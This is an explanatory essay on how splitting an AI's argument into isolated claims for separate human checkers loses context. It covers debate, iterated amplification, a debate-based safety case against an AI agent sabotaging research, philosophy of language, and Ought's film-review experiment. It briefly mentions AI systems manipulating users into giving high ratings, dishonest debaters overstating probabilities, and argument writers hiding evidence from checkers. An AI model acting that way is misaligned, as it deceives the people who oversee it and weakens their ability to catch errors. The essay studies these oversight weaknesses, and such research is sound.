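# Context loss when reasoning is split into isolated claims for separate human checkers

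## Why reasoning is divided among checkers who each see one piece

Factored cognition means solving or checking a hard problem by dividing it into small pieces and giving each piece to someone who need not know the rest. Since about 2018, AI safety researchers have studied it as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too specialized for any one person to follow. A long argument is divided among several human checkers (often called judges in the experiments), who each assess one piece. This spares each checker most of the reading, but it also removes most of the context, meaning everything outside a claim's own words that bears on what the claim means or whether it is true. How well people judge without that context is still a fairly open empirical question.

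### Work that one person cannot judge

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgement. People compare or rate a system's outputs, and training then makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works only while people can tell good work from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes three increasingly difficult kinds of task. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. They cannot perform others but can still recognise good performance, as with a simulated robot's backflip. In the hardest kind, they cannot tell whether a finished answer is right, because its flaws are too subtle to spot without help.

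*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale" and gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. A system could be trained on how the economy did several years later, but it would learn very slowly from such late feedback. The usual alternative is to reward something measurable that tends to go along with the real goal, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system that optimises hard for it may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

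The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can handle such problems by breaking them down repeatedly until every subtask is easy and self-contained. A subtask is self-contained if someone who has never seen the overall problem can do it. If the overall problem is a hard physics question, a helper should be able to finish the subtask without having read the question, and perhaps without knowing that it involves physics. People in ordinary teams have much more context than this; an engineer who designs a car's brakes, for example, knows they are for a car.

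Ought, a non-profit research organisation that ran many of the human experiments on the subject, spoke of "mostly context-free contributions" and offered a thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*. In it, a person has 15 minutes at a computer to work something out and can hand up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each by their own clocks. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, the second layer alone has 10,000 helpers. None of them has time to learn a new field, so whatever the group can do beyond a single member must come from how it divides the work.

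In a hypothetical case, an AI system in a hospital recommends 400 milligrams a day of a drug and argues that the dose is safe for the patient. The doctor doesn't have time to read both the patient's file and the drug's long dosing guide, so the system lays out its argument as a claim tree. The tree consists of a root claim ("this dose is safe for this patient"), the subclaims that support it, and the evidence for each subclaim. Three human checkers then each check one subclaim.

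| Checker | Claim | What the checker sees |
|---|---|---|
| A | The patient weighs 40 kilograms. | One line of the nursing notes |
| B | The highest safe dose of the drug is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. | One sentence from the dosing guide |
| C | For a person of 40 kilograms, 400 milligrams a day does not exceed 10 milligrams per kilogram. | The claim alone |

All three accept their claims, and the doctor approves the dose. C's claim is self-contained because it is only arithmetic, but B's is not. Suppose the next sentence of the guide halves the limit for people with weak kidneys, and a blood test elsewhere in the file shows that this patient's kidneys are failing. The safe limit is then 200 milligrams, and the patient is about to get twice that. Anyone shown only that one sentence would have accepted B's claim, so B was not careless, but B would have rejected it with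 the guide and the file open. This is context loss, which occurs when a checker who sees a claim alone reaches a different verdict than they would with the full context, or reaches none.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei built the hypothesis into a training method called iterated amplification. A human expert, H, works with several copies of an AI assistant, X. To help answer a question, H asks a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, and a copy of X answers each. H then uses the replies to answer the original question. X trains on the original questions paired with the team's final answers, so that it learns to produce alone the answers that previously took the whole team. H then works with copies of the improved X, and the team can answer slightly harder questions, which supply the next round of training data.

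At first X answers at random, so it doesn't help H. H can answer a few easy questions unaided, and X learns to answer those first and improves from there. Beth Barnes, who worked on OpenAI's debate experiments, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the second model this process produces imitates a tree of helpers two levels deep, and that repeating the process leads towards a model that imitates a very large tree.

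One of the toy problems in the 2018 paper divides cleanly. A permutation $\sigma$ shuffles 64 items, and the task is to find where item $x$ ends up after sixteen shuffles, $\sigma^{16}(x)$. H asks one copy for $\sigma^{8}(x)$, gets back some item $y$, and asks another copy for $\sigma^{8}(y)$. The second copy needs the permutation, but it doesn't need to be told where $y$ came from or that the original question involves sixteen shuffles. Across five tasks of this kind, the method learned almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the question-splitting procedure, while ordinary training took tens of millions of worked examples.

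However, that procedure was a hand-written algorithm, so no human did any splitting. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. They hope that H, given a question about a hundred-page design document, would look at small parts of it as needed and divide the question into pieces that depend on less and less of the text, until each piece depends only on isolated facts. This hope fails in the dosing case because checker B's isolated fact depended on the sentence after it.

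Their argument that real tasks will divide well enough has two main supports. First, the division need not be efficient, because X has something to learn if ten copies working together do even slightly better than one. Second, human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives, which copies of X would not have. The comparison with organisations is good evidence that people can pool their work, but weaker evidence for the hypothesis itself, because colleagues usually know what the project is and can ask each other questions.

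### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed a scheme in which an opponent chooses which piece of an argument a person should examine. Two AI debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater trains to maximise its own chance of winning. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

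In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither lists the beaches or the average temperatures. The full reason for the right answer is the tree of every possible argument and counterargument, which is far too big to show anyone, but a debate follows only one path down it. If both debaters are strong, the path they choose is evidence about the arguments they left out, just as an amateur can learn something about which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play one game. In the hospital example, a competent opponent would skip the patient's weight and the arithmetic and challenge B's claim by quoting the next sentence of the guide.

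For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below $2^{20}$, which is a little over a million. She must also give the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it, Bob points again, and after twenty halvings they disagree about one number. The judge only has to add and subtract counts, then test that number for primality.

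Irving, Christiano and Amodei describe this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm $J$ that answers yes or no. Alone, $J(q)$ can solve only the easy problems, the class P. If a debater may supply supporting evidence $x$, the question becomes whether $\exists x\, J(q,x)$, which covers NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. If an opponent may reply with $y$, it becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\, J(q,x,y)$. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play reaches PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. They call this only an analogy, since it assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never misreads a claim.

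The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a machine judge, a classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels chosen by the debaters. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. So a judge with almost no context can do well if opponents choose what it sees and cannot forge it. But sentences, unlike pixels, can change meaning depending on what surrounds them.

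Versions of debate differ in how much of the exchange the judge sees. In the 2018 game, the judge sees all of it, and the exchange stays short because it never branches. In recursive versions, the debaters narrow the dispute to one subproblem after another, and the judge rules only on the last. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* instead describes a plan in which the judge evaluates the entire argument as one continuous dialogue, with no tree and no single decisive claim to focus on. The researchers expected this approach to be less brittle, but they also expected that some questions would take enormous effort to resolve and that others would perhaps be impossible.

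A reader of the whole transcript can notice that a statement on page nine does not fit one on page two, but has to read all nine pages, and an argument too long for the reader to finish gets no verdict. A checker who sees only one step (a claim together with the subclaims or quotations offered directly in its support) has the same workload however large the argument becomes, but cannot compare page nine with page two. Anthropic's early results do not show which approach is better for people, because the judge was also a language model. It saw both sides' arguments about a hidden passage and reached 77.7% accuracy after training, compared with 67.0% for a similarly trained judge that saw no arguments.

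### From producing answers to judging them

In iterated amplification as Christiano and colleagues first tested it, the pieces are combined to produce an answer, which is called factored generation. In debate and in the hospital case, the pieces are used to judge an existing answer, which is called factored evaluation. Ought started with generation. In late 2018, it had small groups answer reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, by splitting them into subquestions. It switched to evaluation in March 2019.

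Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) illustrates the difference between generation and evaluation experiments with a trivial task. In a generation experiment, a participant lists all the nouns in a sentence. In an evaluation experiment, the participant decides whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the question of what the nouns are. Ought moved from generation to evaluation partly to avoid wasting the abilities of experts and of AI systems trained in the ordinary way. If they can already produce good answers, there is no benefit in rebuilding those answers from fragments, but a way to tell which answers are good is still needed. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku.

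Another reason was that generating an answer to any interesting question took enormous trees of subquestions. Ought could have shrunk them by letting fully informed participants answer the routine branches and letting adversaries pick out the branches where decomposition seemed most likely to fail, but that set-up is already close to factored evaluation. The last reason concerned training. A generated answer is a demonstration, and a system that cannot copy it exactly needs some measure of how far off its own answer is. Evaluation provides one by determining which of two answers is better.

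These are good reasons, but the Sudoku example makes them look stronger than they are. The rules of a Sudoku fit in a sentence and everything relevant is on the grid, so a checker given one row can say for certain whether it repeats a digit. An argument about a patient or a policy has no such clear limit on what is relevant. Evaluation did not solve the problem of size either, and Ought soon had very large trees of evaluations too.

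### The assumption in current proposals

The most detailed recent plan to rely on debate is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent working inside the company will not sabotage the research. The argument depends on several things that nobody can yet supply, including a guarantee against arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. It also depends on "good human input", meaning that people's judgements, or a model's simulation of them, must reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions that reach a human.

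Buhl and colleagues count a debate as successful if its result approximates that of an imaginary procedure, far too large to carry out. The procedure would write out every argument and counterargument and ask a human judge about every leaf claim, meaning every claim that is divided no further. They use this standard because debate is meant for questions where the truth is out of reach, so the system's answers cannot be checked against it. The standard depends heavily on the human judges, because if they make systematic errors at the leaves, the procedure goes wrong and even a flawless debate reproduces the mistake.

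The paper focuses on systematic errors, mostly biases, emotional appeals and failures of reasoning, because random slips should average out over many rounds of training. Context loss is also a systematic error. Nearly all of a hundred people in checker B's position would accept the same sentence from the dosing guide, so taking a vote among them would only make the wrong verdict look more certain.

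To support the assumption, Buhl and colleagues would run trial debates and, in fields like mathematics, compare people's verdicts with known answers. They concede that good results there may not carry over to questions nobody can verify. They expect human input to be among the hardest parts of the case, but are "tentatively optimistic" that better tools, better-chosen judges, and rules against the kinds of claim that people reliably get wrong would help.

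Work from 2026 still gives reasons to doubt this assumption. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an oversight process that still "bottoms out in human judgement", even though the human is fast becoming its weak point. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists context-sensitive judgement and the limits of checkers' expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that debate may fail when the pieces are put back together, for lack of a good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, two subclaims that rest on the same faulty blood test can look like two independent reasons.

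Some of this can be tested directly, since people can play every part in these schemes before AI systems can. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from August 2025, calls for such experiments. It notes that nobody had yet tried prover-estimator debate with human participants. This is the protocol that Buhl and colleagues had in mind, in which one side offers subclaims and the other assigns each a probability.

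## When a claim can be judged on its own

Experiments with human checkers need to distinguish verdicts that are wrong for lack of context from those that would have been wrong anyway. The cleanest way is to compare the same checker's verdicts with and without the context. For a claim $c$, let $V(c)$ be the verdict a checker gives after seeing only the claim and its attached evidence. Let $V(c,K)$ be the verdict the same checker would give with the full context $K$ and enough time to read it. Context loss has occurred if $V(c) \neq V(c,K)$. Otherwise, the claim is self-contained, at least for that checker.

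Comparing the same checker's verdicts with and without the full file excludes errors that missing context didn't cause. Someone who can't multiply might accept a multiplication error in the hospital's dosing argument, but they would also accept it with the full file open. The standard is the checker's verdict with the full file, which can itself be wrong, for instance if the file contains a persuasive but mistaken note from another doctor.

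Nobody can measure the difference exactly, because a person who has read the file can't unread it. An experimenter can show people the claim first and the file afterwards, though they may cling to their first answer. Another option is to give one group the claim alone and another group the claim with the file, but this compares similar people instead of the same person. A deeper difficulty is that no real person will ever give the verdict $V(c,K)$ for the very long arguments that debate and amplification are meant to handle.

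Checker B saw only the sentence of the dosing guide that gives a limit of 10 milligrams per kilogram. The next sentence halves that limit for patients with weak kidneys. If the patient's kidneys are healthy, the missing sentence does no harm, because B accepts the limit and would still accept it after reading on. If the kidneys are failing, B confidently accepts a limit that is too high. B might also know enough about drugs to suspect that kidneys matter, and decline to give a verdict based on one sentence.

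A missing verdict causes a delay, but everyone can see it, and whoever runs the scheme can send B another page of the guide. A confident wrong verdict looks exactly like a correct one. Requiring checkers to choose between yes and no therefore probably makes a scheme somewhat less safe, because checkers will guess where they would otherwise have left a visible gap.

### Five kinds of dependence

Context can matter to a claim in at least five ways, and the dosing argument is open to all of them.

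**Reference.** "The patient weighs 40 kilograms" depends on who the patient is and when they were weighed. Suppose the nursing note dates from admission three weeks ago, and the patient has since dropped to 34 kilograms. Their limit is now 340 milligrams a day, so 400 is too much even with healthy kidneys. Checker A accepts the claim because the note matches it word for word. If the claim had said "weighs 40 kilograms today" and the note had included its date, A would have had reason to hesitate.

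"Dose" can mean the amount a patient takes at one time or the total for a day. In a variant of the case, the patient takes 400 milligrams twice a day and the chart reads "dose: 400 mg". A checker who sees only the chart will accept the claim that the dose is 400 milligrams, which is true of the amount taken at one time. But the guide's limit applies to the daily total, which for this patient is 800 milligrams. The checker has no reason to ask which sense matters, so the argument can switch from one sense to the other, which is equivocation.

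**Presupposition.** Some claims take for granted that something exists. The standard example is "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so the sentence is hardly true, but calling it false suggests that France has a king who isn't bald. B's claim, "The highest safe dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram", likewise takes for granted that some dose is safe. If the guide forbids combining the drug with another medicine the patient takes, no dose is safe for them, and B, who is focused on the number, may never think of that.

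Logicians can remedy this by rewriting sentences about "the so-and-so" so that the assumption of existence becomes a separate premise that a reader can deny, as Quine does in *Word and Object* (1960). B's claim would become "Some dose of the drug is safe for this patient, and the highest such dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram", and B would notice that nobody had offered evidence for the first half. Quine values the extra premises as "an articulation of the inarticulate", though he admits that the rewriting makes sentences cumbersome.

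**Unstated standards.** A drug that seriously harms one patient in a thousand may count as safe for treating pneumonia but unsafe for treating a headache. The writer of a dosing guide had some acceptable level of risk in mind, presumably for a typical adult, and a doctor with a frail patient may want a lower one. "Unlikely" is also open to interpretation. One checker will accept "a bad reaction is unlikely" if the chance is one in ten, while another wants it below one in a hundred. Checkers will often disagree or hesitate over such claims, which at least shows that something is missing. The usual fix is to replace the word with a number.

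**Background evidence.** This was B's original problem. Unlike in the other cases, B fully understood the claim, and the evidence B saw supported it, but a sentence B never saw cancelled that support. B would still wrongly accept the claim even if someone added the date, specified the sense of "dose", stated what the claim presupposes and put a number on "safe".

Rewriting can help with missing evidence only if the writer already knows what is missing. Someone who has read the next sentence of the guide can write "For adults with healthy kidneys, the highest safe dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram." That claim is true and B can check it. It also shows that the argument still needs a claim that this patient's kidneys are healthy. A writer who has not read the next sentence, or who wants to hide it, won't add the condition about healthy kidneys.

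### Asking which answer is better

The researchers who tested debate with people at OpenAI also ran into the King of France problem. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the team's aim in late 2019 as letting people get correct and helpful answers from experts without being experts themselves. The judges had to rule on small pieces of an argument, and in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call the question of whether a claim is true "notoriously ambiguous". They replaced it with the question of which answer is better. In each round, the debaters pose subquestions and answer them, and either debater may offer an alternative to the other's answer.

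If the question is "What colour is the King of France's hair?", one debater might answer "He is bald" and the other "France has no king". A judge can prefer the second answer without deciding whether the first is false or flawed in some other way. In the original game of Irving and colleagues, the judge made such a comparison only once, at the end. The later rules apply this comparison to every subquestion.

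Choosing between two answers also makes the checker's exact standard matter less. To answer "Is 400 milligrams safe?", a checker needs some idea of how safe is safe enough. "How much can this patient take each day, 400 milligrams or 200?" is easier because the checker can apply the same standard to both answers. The larger benefit is probably that a rival answer adds context. If one debater answers "10 milligrams per kilogram" and the other answers "5, because this patient's kidneys are failing", B learns that kidneys matter without reading the guide.

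That benefit depends on what the rival debater knows. If neither debater knows about the blood test, both answers contain the same gap, and B will pick the better of two wrong answers. A comparison can also hide an assumption that both debaters share. If they argue over whether the limit is 10 or 12 milligrams per kilogram, B has no reason to ask whether the patient should take the drug at all.

Answers that contain probabilities need extra care. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater gives that figure, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. A judge who finds out whether the claim is true will prefer the bolder answer whenever it is, so the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore score such answers with a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which a debater expects to do best by reporting the probability they really believe, and they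 train debaters to maximise the expected score instead of the number of wins. Under the logarithmic version of such a rule, the honest debater's average lead per claim is

$$0.98\,\ln\frac{0.98}{0.9999} + 0.02\,\ln\frac{0.02}{0.0001} \approx 0.086.$$

The honest debater loses about 0.02 points each time the claim is true but gains about 5.3 when it is false. If two claims in a hundred are false, the two gains outweigh the 98 losses.

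### Whether context can always be written into the sentence

Most of these repairs add words to a claim. Philosophers of language have long disagreed about whether adding enough words could make any claim understandable without its context. The answer affects how far anyone could extend the method.

The case for judging claims on their own starts with what Quine calls eternal sentences, whose truth value never changes with the speaker or the time. "The door is open" is not eternal, because its truth depends on which door is meant and when. Quine would make it eternal by specifying the door and replacing the present tense with a date and time. Sentences of mathematics and theoretical science tend to be eternal already. Reports of single events can be too, if they identify the people, places and times objectively. Checker A's claim might become "At 8 a.m. on 3 March 2026, the patient with record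 number 5521 weighed 40 kilograms."

The French philosopher Recanati, in *Contextualism and Anti-Contextualism in the Philosophy of Language*, states the general principle in order to attack it. For every statement that someone can make with a context-dependent sentence, there is supposed to be an eternal sentence that makes the same statement in any context. Philosophers call principles of this kind effability. The argument for it has two premises:

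1. A sentence with a settled meaning changes its truth value between contexts only because a few of its expressions, such as "I", "now" and "the door", take their reference from the circumstances.
2. Each of those expressions has a replacement that picks out the same thing in all circumstances.

If both premises hold, a writer can replace every context-dependent expression. On this view, context is merely a convenience. Recanati quotes the philosopher Jerrold Katz, who held that we use context-dependent sentences because they let us "speak far more concisely than otherwise".

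A stronger principle is that for every thought, some sentence captures it exactly, though even many supporters of the weaker principle don't need this one. The linguists Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson object that people often locate things on a private mental map with themselves at the centre, and that no public sentence can reproduce such a map. Recanati accepts the objection but notes that it doesn't affect the weaker principle, because a statement is public and doesn't include the speaker's private way of thinking about its subject. A claim given to a checker is also a public statement, so only the weaker principle matters for factored evaluation.

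Names and descriptions are a problem for Premise 2. Many people have been named "Aristotle", and Recanati thinks a name works like "I", with a rule that picks out different people in different contexts. A full description may avoid this problem, but if it uses coordinates in space and time, something must fix where the coordinates start. Record number 5521 identifies a patient only for someone who knows which hospital's records to open. Adding the hospital's name and city would be enough for any real checker, though a philosopher could object that cities can share a name.

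Travis (1996), in *Meaning's Role in Truth*, raises a more serious objection to Premise 1. In his example, a squash ball is rebounding from the wall. Someone wants to know what shape these balls take on the rebound, and a spectator says "The ball is round." This is false, because the impact has squashed the ball into an ovoid. But if a newcomer to the game, who can see only a blur, asks what shape the ball is and gets the same reply, the reply is true, because a squash ball is a round sort of ball, unlike a small rugby ball. In both cases the ball and the time are clear, and "round" has its ordinary meaning. Travis calls this occasion-sensitivity and thinks most English sentences have it.

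Travis argues that the occasion on which the speaker made the remark settles whether it is true. If judges applied their own ideas of roundness instead, two people with different but reasonable ideas could give opposite verdicts on the same remark and both be right, which he thinks is impossible. If he is right, isolated checkers will have trouble judging such remarks, because the occasion is part of the context that they cannot see when the work is divided.

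The British linguist Robyn Carston makes a similar case about communication. Her underdeterminacy thesis holds that the linguistic meaning of a sentence does not fix what a speaker says by uttering it. *Meaning underdetermines what is said, therefore utterances express many propositions* (Hodgson, 2018) discusses one of her examples, "This steak is raw", which in a restaurant usually means that the steak has been cooked, but not enough to eat. In *Linguistic Meaning, Communicated Meaning and Cognitive Pragmatics*, Carston also describes seeing her companion search a low cupboard at breakfast and telling him, "On the top shelf." He understands that the marmalade is on the top shelf, although her words don't mention marmalade and are not a full sentence. She holds that the words of most full sentences also fall short of expressing anything true or false, and that hearers infer the rest.

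Katz and Carston can therefore agree that people constantly rely on context, but they disagree about whether people could do without it. *Robyn Carston on semantics, pragmatics and 'encoding'* (Burton-Roberts, 2005) explains that Carston thinks underdeterminacy is necessary, meaning that a sentence's meaning alone can never fix the proposition it expresses. She therefore rejects eternal sentences, which would express the same proposition in every context. Burton-Roberts finds her case against effability convincing but points out that she repeatedly weakens "never" to "virtually never" and "seldom if ever". He suggests that a general sentence such as "Humans are mammals" might express a complete proposition by its meaning alone. Even a few such exceptions would suggest that dependence on context comes in degrees.

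Recanati would question whether even some very general sentences can be judged without context. "Some triangles are equilateral" seems to be true regardless of context, but a teacher could use it to talk about the triangles on a blackboard. Whether those triangles count as equilateral then depends on how precise the class needs to be, just as "France is hexagonal" is accurate enough for a general but not for a geographer. Recanati grants that opponents can reply to each of these arguments, and mainly wants to show that the dispute is still open.

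The best-known reply comes from Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore. In *Radical and Moderate Pragmatics*, they take up another standard example, "Smith weighs 80kg". Smith has been on a diet, and one morning before breakfast he steps naked onto the scales, which read 80. Later that day a friend at work says that Smith weighs 80kg, and this seems true, even though Smith is wearing a heavy overcoat and has eaten an enormous lunch. At the same moment, Smith is about to enter a lift that can take only another 80 kilograms. If someone says the sentence there, it seems false, and believing it could kill him.

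Adding "naked, early in the morning, before breakfast" to "Smith weighs 80kg" still leaves questions open. Cappelen and Lepore point out that one can go on to ask whether Smith was weighed on Earth or on the moon, and by which standard. Their opponents take these endless questions as proof that the original sentence was incomplete. Cappelen and Lepore conclude that a sentence's meaning doesn't have to answer them. They hold that "Smith weighs 80kg" is true if and only if Smith weighs 80 kilograms, and they see no good reason to add anything to that condition. They also argue against the compromise that only some sentences are incomplete, such as "Steel isn't strong enough", which leaves open what the steel is for. Similar questions can make any sentence look incomplete, so they see no principled way to count only some sentences as incomplete.

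Their book *Insensitive Semantics* (2005) develops this view, arguing that only a few words, such as "I", "this" and "now", take their content from context. On this account, every other part of a sentence contributes the same content whenever it is used, though speakers can use one sentence to assert many different things.

This may preserve the idea that sentences have fixed truth conditions, but it does little to help a checker who needs to know whether Smith and his overcoat will overload the lift. Even if "Smith weighs 80kg" has the same thin meaning there as in the office, the checker still has to work out from the context which weight matters. Cappelen and Lepore have moved the problem from the sentence's meaning to its use, which is what the checker has to judge.

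### A stable verdict is enough

Factored evaluation needs verdicts that would stay the same if the checker saw more, and a claim can meet that standard without being an eternal sentence. A steak straight from the fridge is raw on any reading of "raw", so a checker can safely judge the claim that it is raw, even if Carston is right about the word. An eternal sentence can also fail the standard. B's claim could include a date, the edition of the guide and an exact definition of safety, and B would still get it wrong without the sentence about kidneys. Quine allows for this. A person may accept an eternal sentence one day and reject it the next, and will then say that new evidence changed their mind, since the truth of the sentence can't have changed.

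Endless questions about a claim are also harmless unless their answers would change the verdict. In the dosing case, 400 milligrams is exactly the limit for a patient of 40 kilograms with healthy kidneys. If the 40 kilograms the nurse recorded included a kilogram of clothing, the true limit is 390 milligrams and the dose is too high, so the overcoat question matters here too. Had the system recommended 300 milligrams, the patient would only have needed to weigh 30 kilograms or more for the argument to hold. The claim could then have been "The patient weighs at least 35 kilograms", and the clothing would have made no difference. If the argument has some margin, a writer can often make a claim more stable by claiming less. If it has none, small differences in meaning decide the outcome, and the checker needs to know about them.

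Ordinary conversation works in much the same way. Hodgson discusses a case from the philosopher Ray Buchanan in which a man preparing for a party tells his friend that "every beer is in the bucket". He might mean every beer in the flat or every beer they bought for the party, and he probably has no single version in mind, but his friend understands him anyway. Hodgson attributes this to the remark expressing many propositions at once. Similarly, a checker doesn't need to choose among the reasonable readings of a claim if they all lead to the same verdict. The writer has to separate only the readings that would lead to different verdicts.

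Explicitness, too, can be a matter of degree. Burton-Roberts takes four of Carston's examples, in increasing order of explicitness: "On the table", "She put it there", "Mary put the book on the table", and a version that adds Mary's surname, the book's author and the room. All four can communicate the same thing in the right setting, but he insists that they plainly differ in how much they leave to inference. A rewriter can therefore make a claim much more explicit even if, as Carston believes, no claim can be made fully explicit.

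The OpenAI experiments ran into the philosophers' problem and solved it in a practical way. Some of the physics problems were worded so unclearly that the debaters didn't know which answer was correct, and Barnes and Christiano doubted that even long explanations would remove all the ambiguity. They added a "question-definer", a person who answered the debaters' questions about what a problem meant. This person knew about as much physics as the judge and could read similar problems to learn which simplifications were normal, but didn't see the debate or the answer to the problem. Because the question-definer supplies context on request, nobody has to foresee every question. But someone has to notice that there is a question to ask, and checker B did not.

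A line in a formal proof is the extreme case of a claim that can be judged on its own. All the hypotheses and definitions are explicit, so a checker doesn't have to ask how precise "equilateral" has to be or whether the triangles are the ones on the blackboard. Every line follows from named earlier lines by a stated rule. A checker who has one line, the lines it cites and the relevant definitions will reach the same verdict whether or not they see the rest of the proof. But they can't tell from that line whether the theorem faithfully translates the question someone originally wanted to answer.

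## Missing evidence: an experiment with film reviews

Sentences in a film review often depend heavily on the sentences around them, unlike lines in a formal proof, so reviews are a demanding test for factored evaluation. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (William Saunders and five colleagues, Ought, January 2020) reports an experiment much like the hospital case. Each checker judged one step of an argument about a review without seeing the review or the other steps. Under the most favourable scoring, the checkers together accepted only one of 25 false claims, but also rejected 14 of 24 true ones.

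Ought had planned to test strategies its own staff devised, starting with trees one layer deep, because the trees in its earlier question-and-answer game had tended to grow too large to finish.

### How a review became an argument

For each argument, an Ought employee acting as the expert read a randomly chosen review from film critic Roger Ebert's website. The expert then wrote a root claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and this opinion served as the correct answer. The expert then built a claim tree to support the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, tried to undermine each step with rebuttals, which could only be further quotations.

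Ought prepared each argument at three depths, which differed in how much support the checkers saw.

| Depth | What the checker judges | What the checker sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The root claim | The root claim alone |
| 1 | Whether quotations support the root claim | The root claim, 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebuttals |
| 2, root step | Whether the subclaims support the root claim | The root claim, up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals |
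| 2, other steps | Whether quotations support one subclaim | The subclaim, its supporting quotations and the rebuttals |

The character limits set a context budget, which is the most text a checker may read for one step. A review might be 5,000 characters long, so 200 characters of quotation would be about 4% of it.

Checkers answered with a probability from 0% to 100%. Those at the root step of a depth-2 tree assumed that all the subclaims were true and estimated how likely the root claim was on that assumption. Other checkers estimated how likely each subclaim was, given the quotations.

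In the hospital's dosing argument, a rebutter could show checker B the sentence about weak kidneys. So Ought's design could already fix the simplest kind of missing evidence, where one short sentence changes the verdict.

### From many answers to one verdict

At least four people judged each step. Ought had concluded from its earlier game that even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text, and that a dishonest expert should never win just because one person made a mistake.

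The verdict on a step depended on two settings, a percentile and a threshold. The step passed if the chosen percentile of these answers was above the threshold. If four people answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for example, the 50th percentile is 25%, the 25th is 17.5% and the 1st is 10.3%, almost the lowest answer. A low percentile therefore gives more weight to the people with the most doubts.

An argument passed only if all its steps did, a rule Ought calls "weakest-link" semantics. The rule suits the dosing argument, which fails if either the patient's weight or the dose limit is wrong. It can also reject an argument that has more support than it needs. If a critic praises a film's acting, script and music, any two of these might be enough to show that the critic liked the film, but the argument still fails if the checkers reject the subclaim about the music.

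In Ought's terms, a false positive is a claim that the method accepts but the expert considers false, and a false negative is a claim that the method rejects but the expert considers true. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepts, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Ought cared most about precision, which is a sensible priority for supervising AI systems because accepting a false claim about safety is usually worse than asking for a better argument.

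### Results at each depth

Ought built 51 trees and analysed only the 49 in which every step had at least four judgements. The root claim was true in 24 of these and false in 25. The checkers made 2,722 judgements in all.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 49 | 49 | 207 |
| Judgements | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
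| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The verdicts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, although Ought describes the analysis as covering 49. The two extra trees make little difference to the rates.

Depth 0 tested whether people could guess the answers from the claims alone, and they couldn't. The median answer was 50% for both true and false claims, and when participants had to choose between true and false, they were right about only 20 of the 51 claims. Any improvement at the other depths therefore came from the arguments and quotations.

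The improvement is harder to measure than the table suggests. Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to get the highest recall with precision above 80%. Such fitting can be misleading. At depth 0, the checkers had no evidence, yet the fitted rule reached perfect precision because it accepted only two claims and both happened to be true. The same settings would probably do worse on new reviews at every depth. For comparison, rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

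Depth 2 produced only one more correct verdict than depth 1 (34 out of 49 against 33 out of 51), and Ought says its results do not show whether the two depths differ significantly. Depth-2 checkers at the root step could also read up to 200 characters more than depth-1 checkers, though some of the extra text was uninformative standard wording. The experiment gives some evidence that short quotations and rebuttals help people who haven't read the source, but it doesn't show that a second layer of subclaims helps further. The case for using factored evaluation on very long arguments depends on additional layers being useful.

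### Disagreement among checkers

Ought expected that combining several answers would correct for occasional mistakes. Instead, people who saw the same claim and quotations disagreed widely about how likely the claim was to be true. They still gave true claims higher probabilities than false ones. Nearly everyone was confident in some of the true claims, but there was no false claim that they rejected with similar agreement.

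Checkers also tended to believe what they read. The average answer was above 50% for most steps, including those whose claims the expert had written to be false. If Ought had used the average, it would have accepted more false claims. Using a low percentile partly offsets this tendency. At the 25th percentile, nine trees with false root claims had a step below 25%, compared with one tree with a true root claim.

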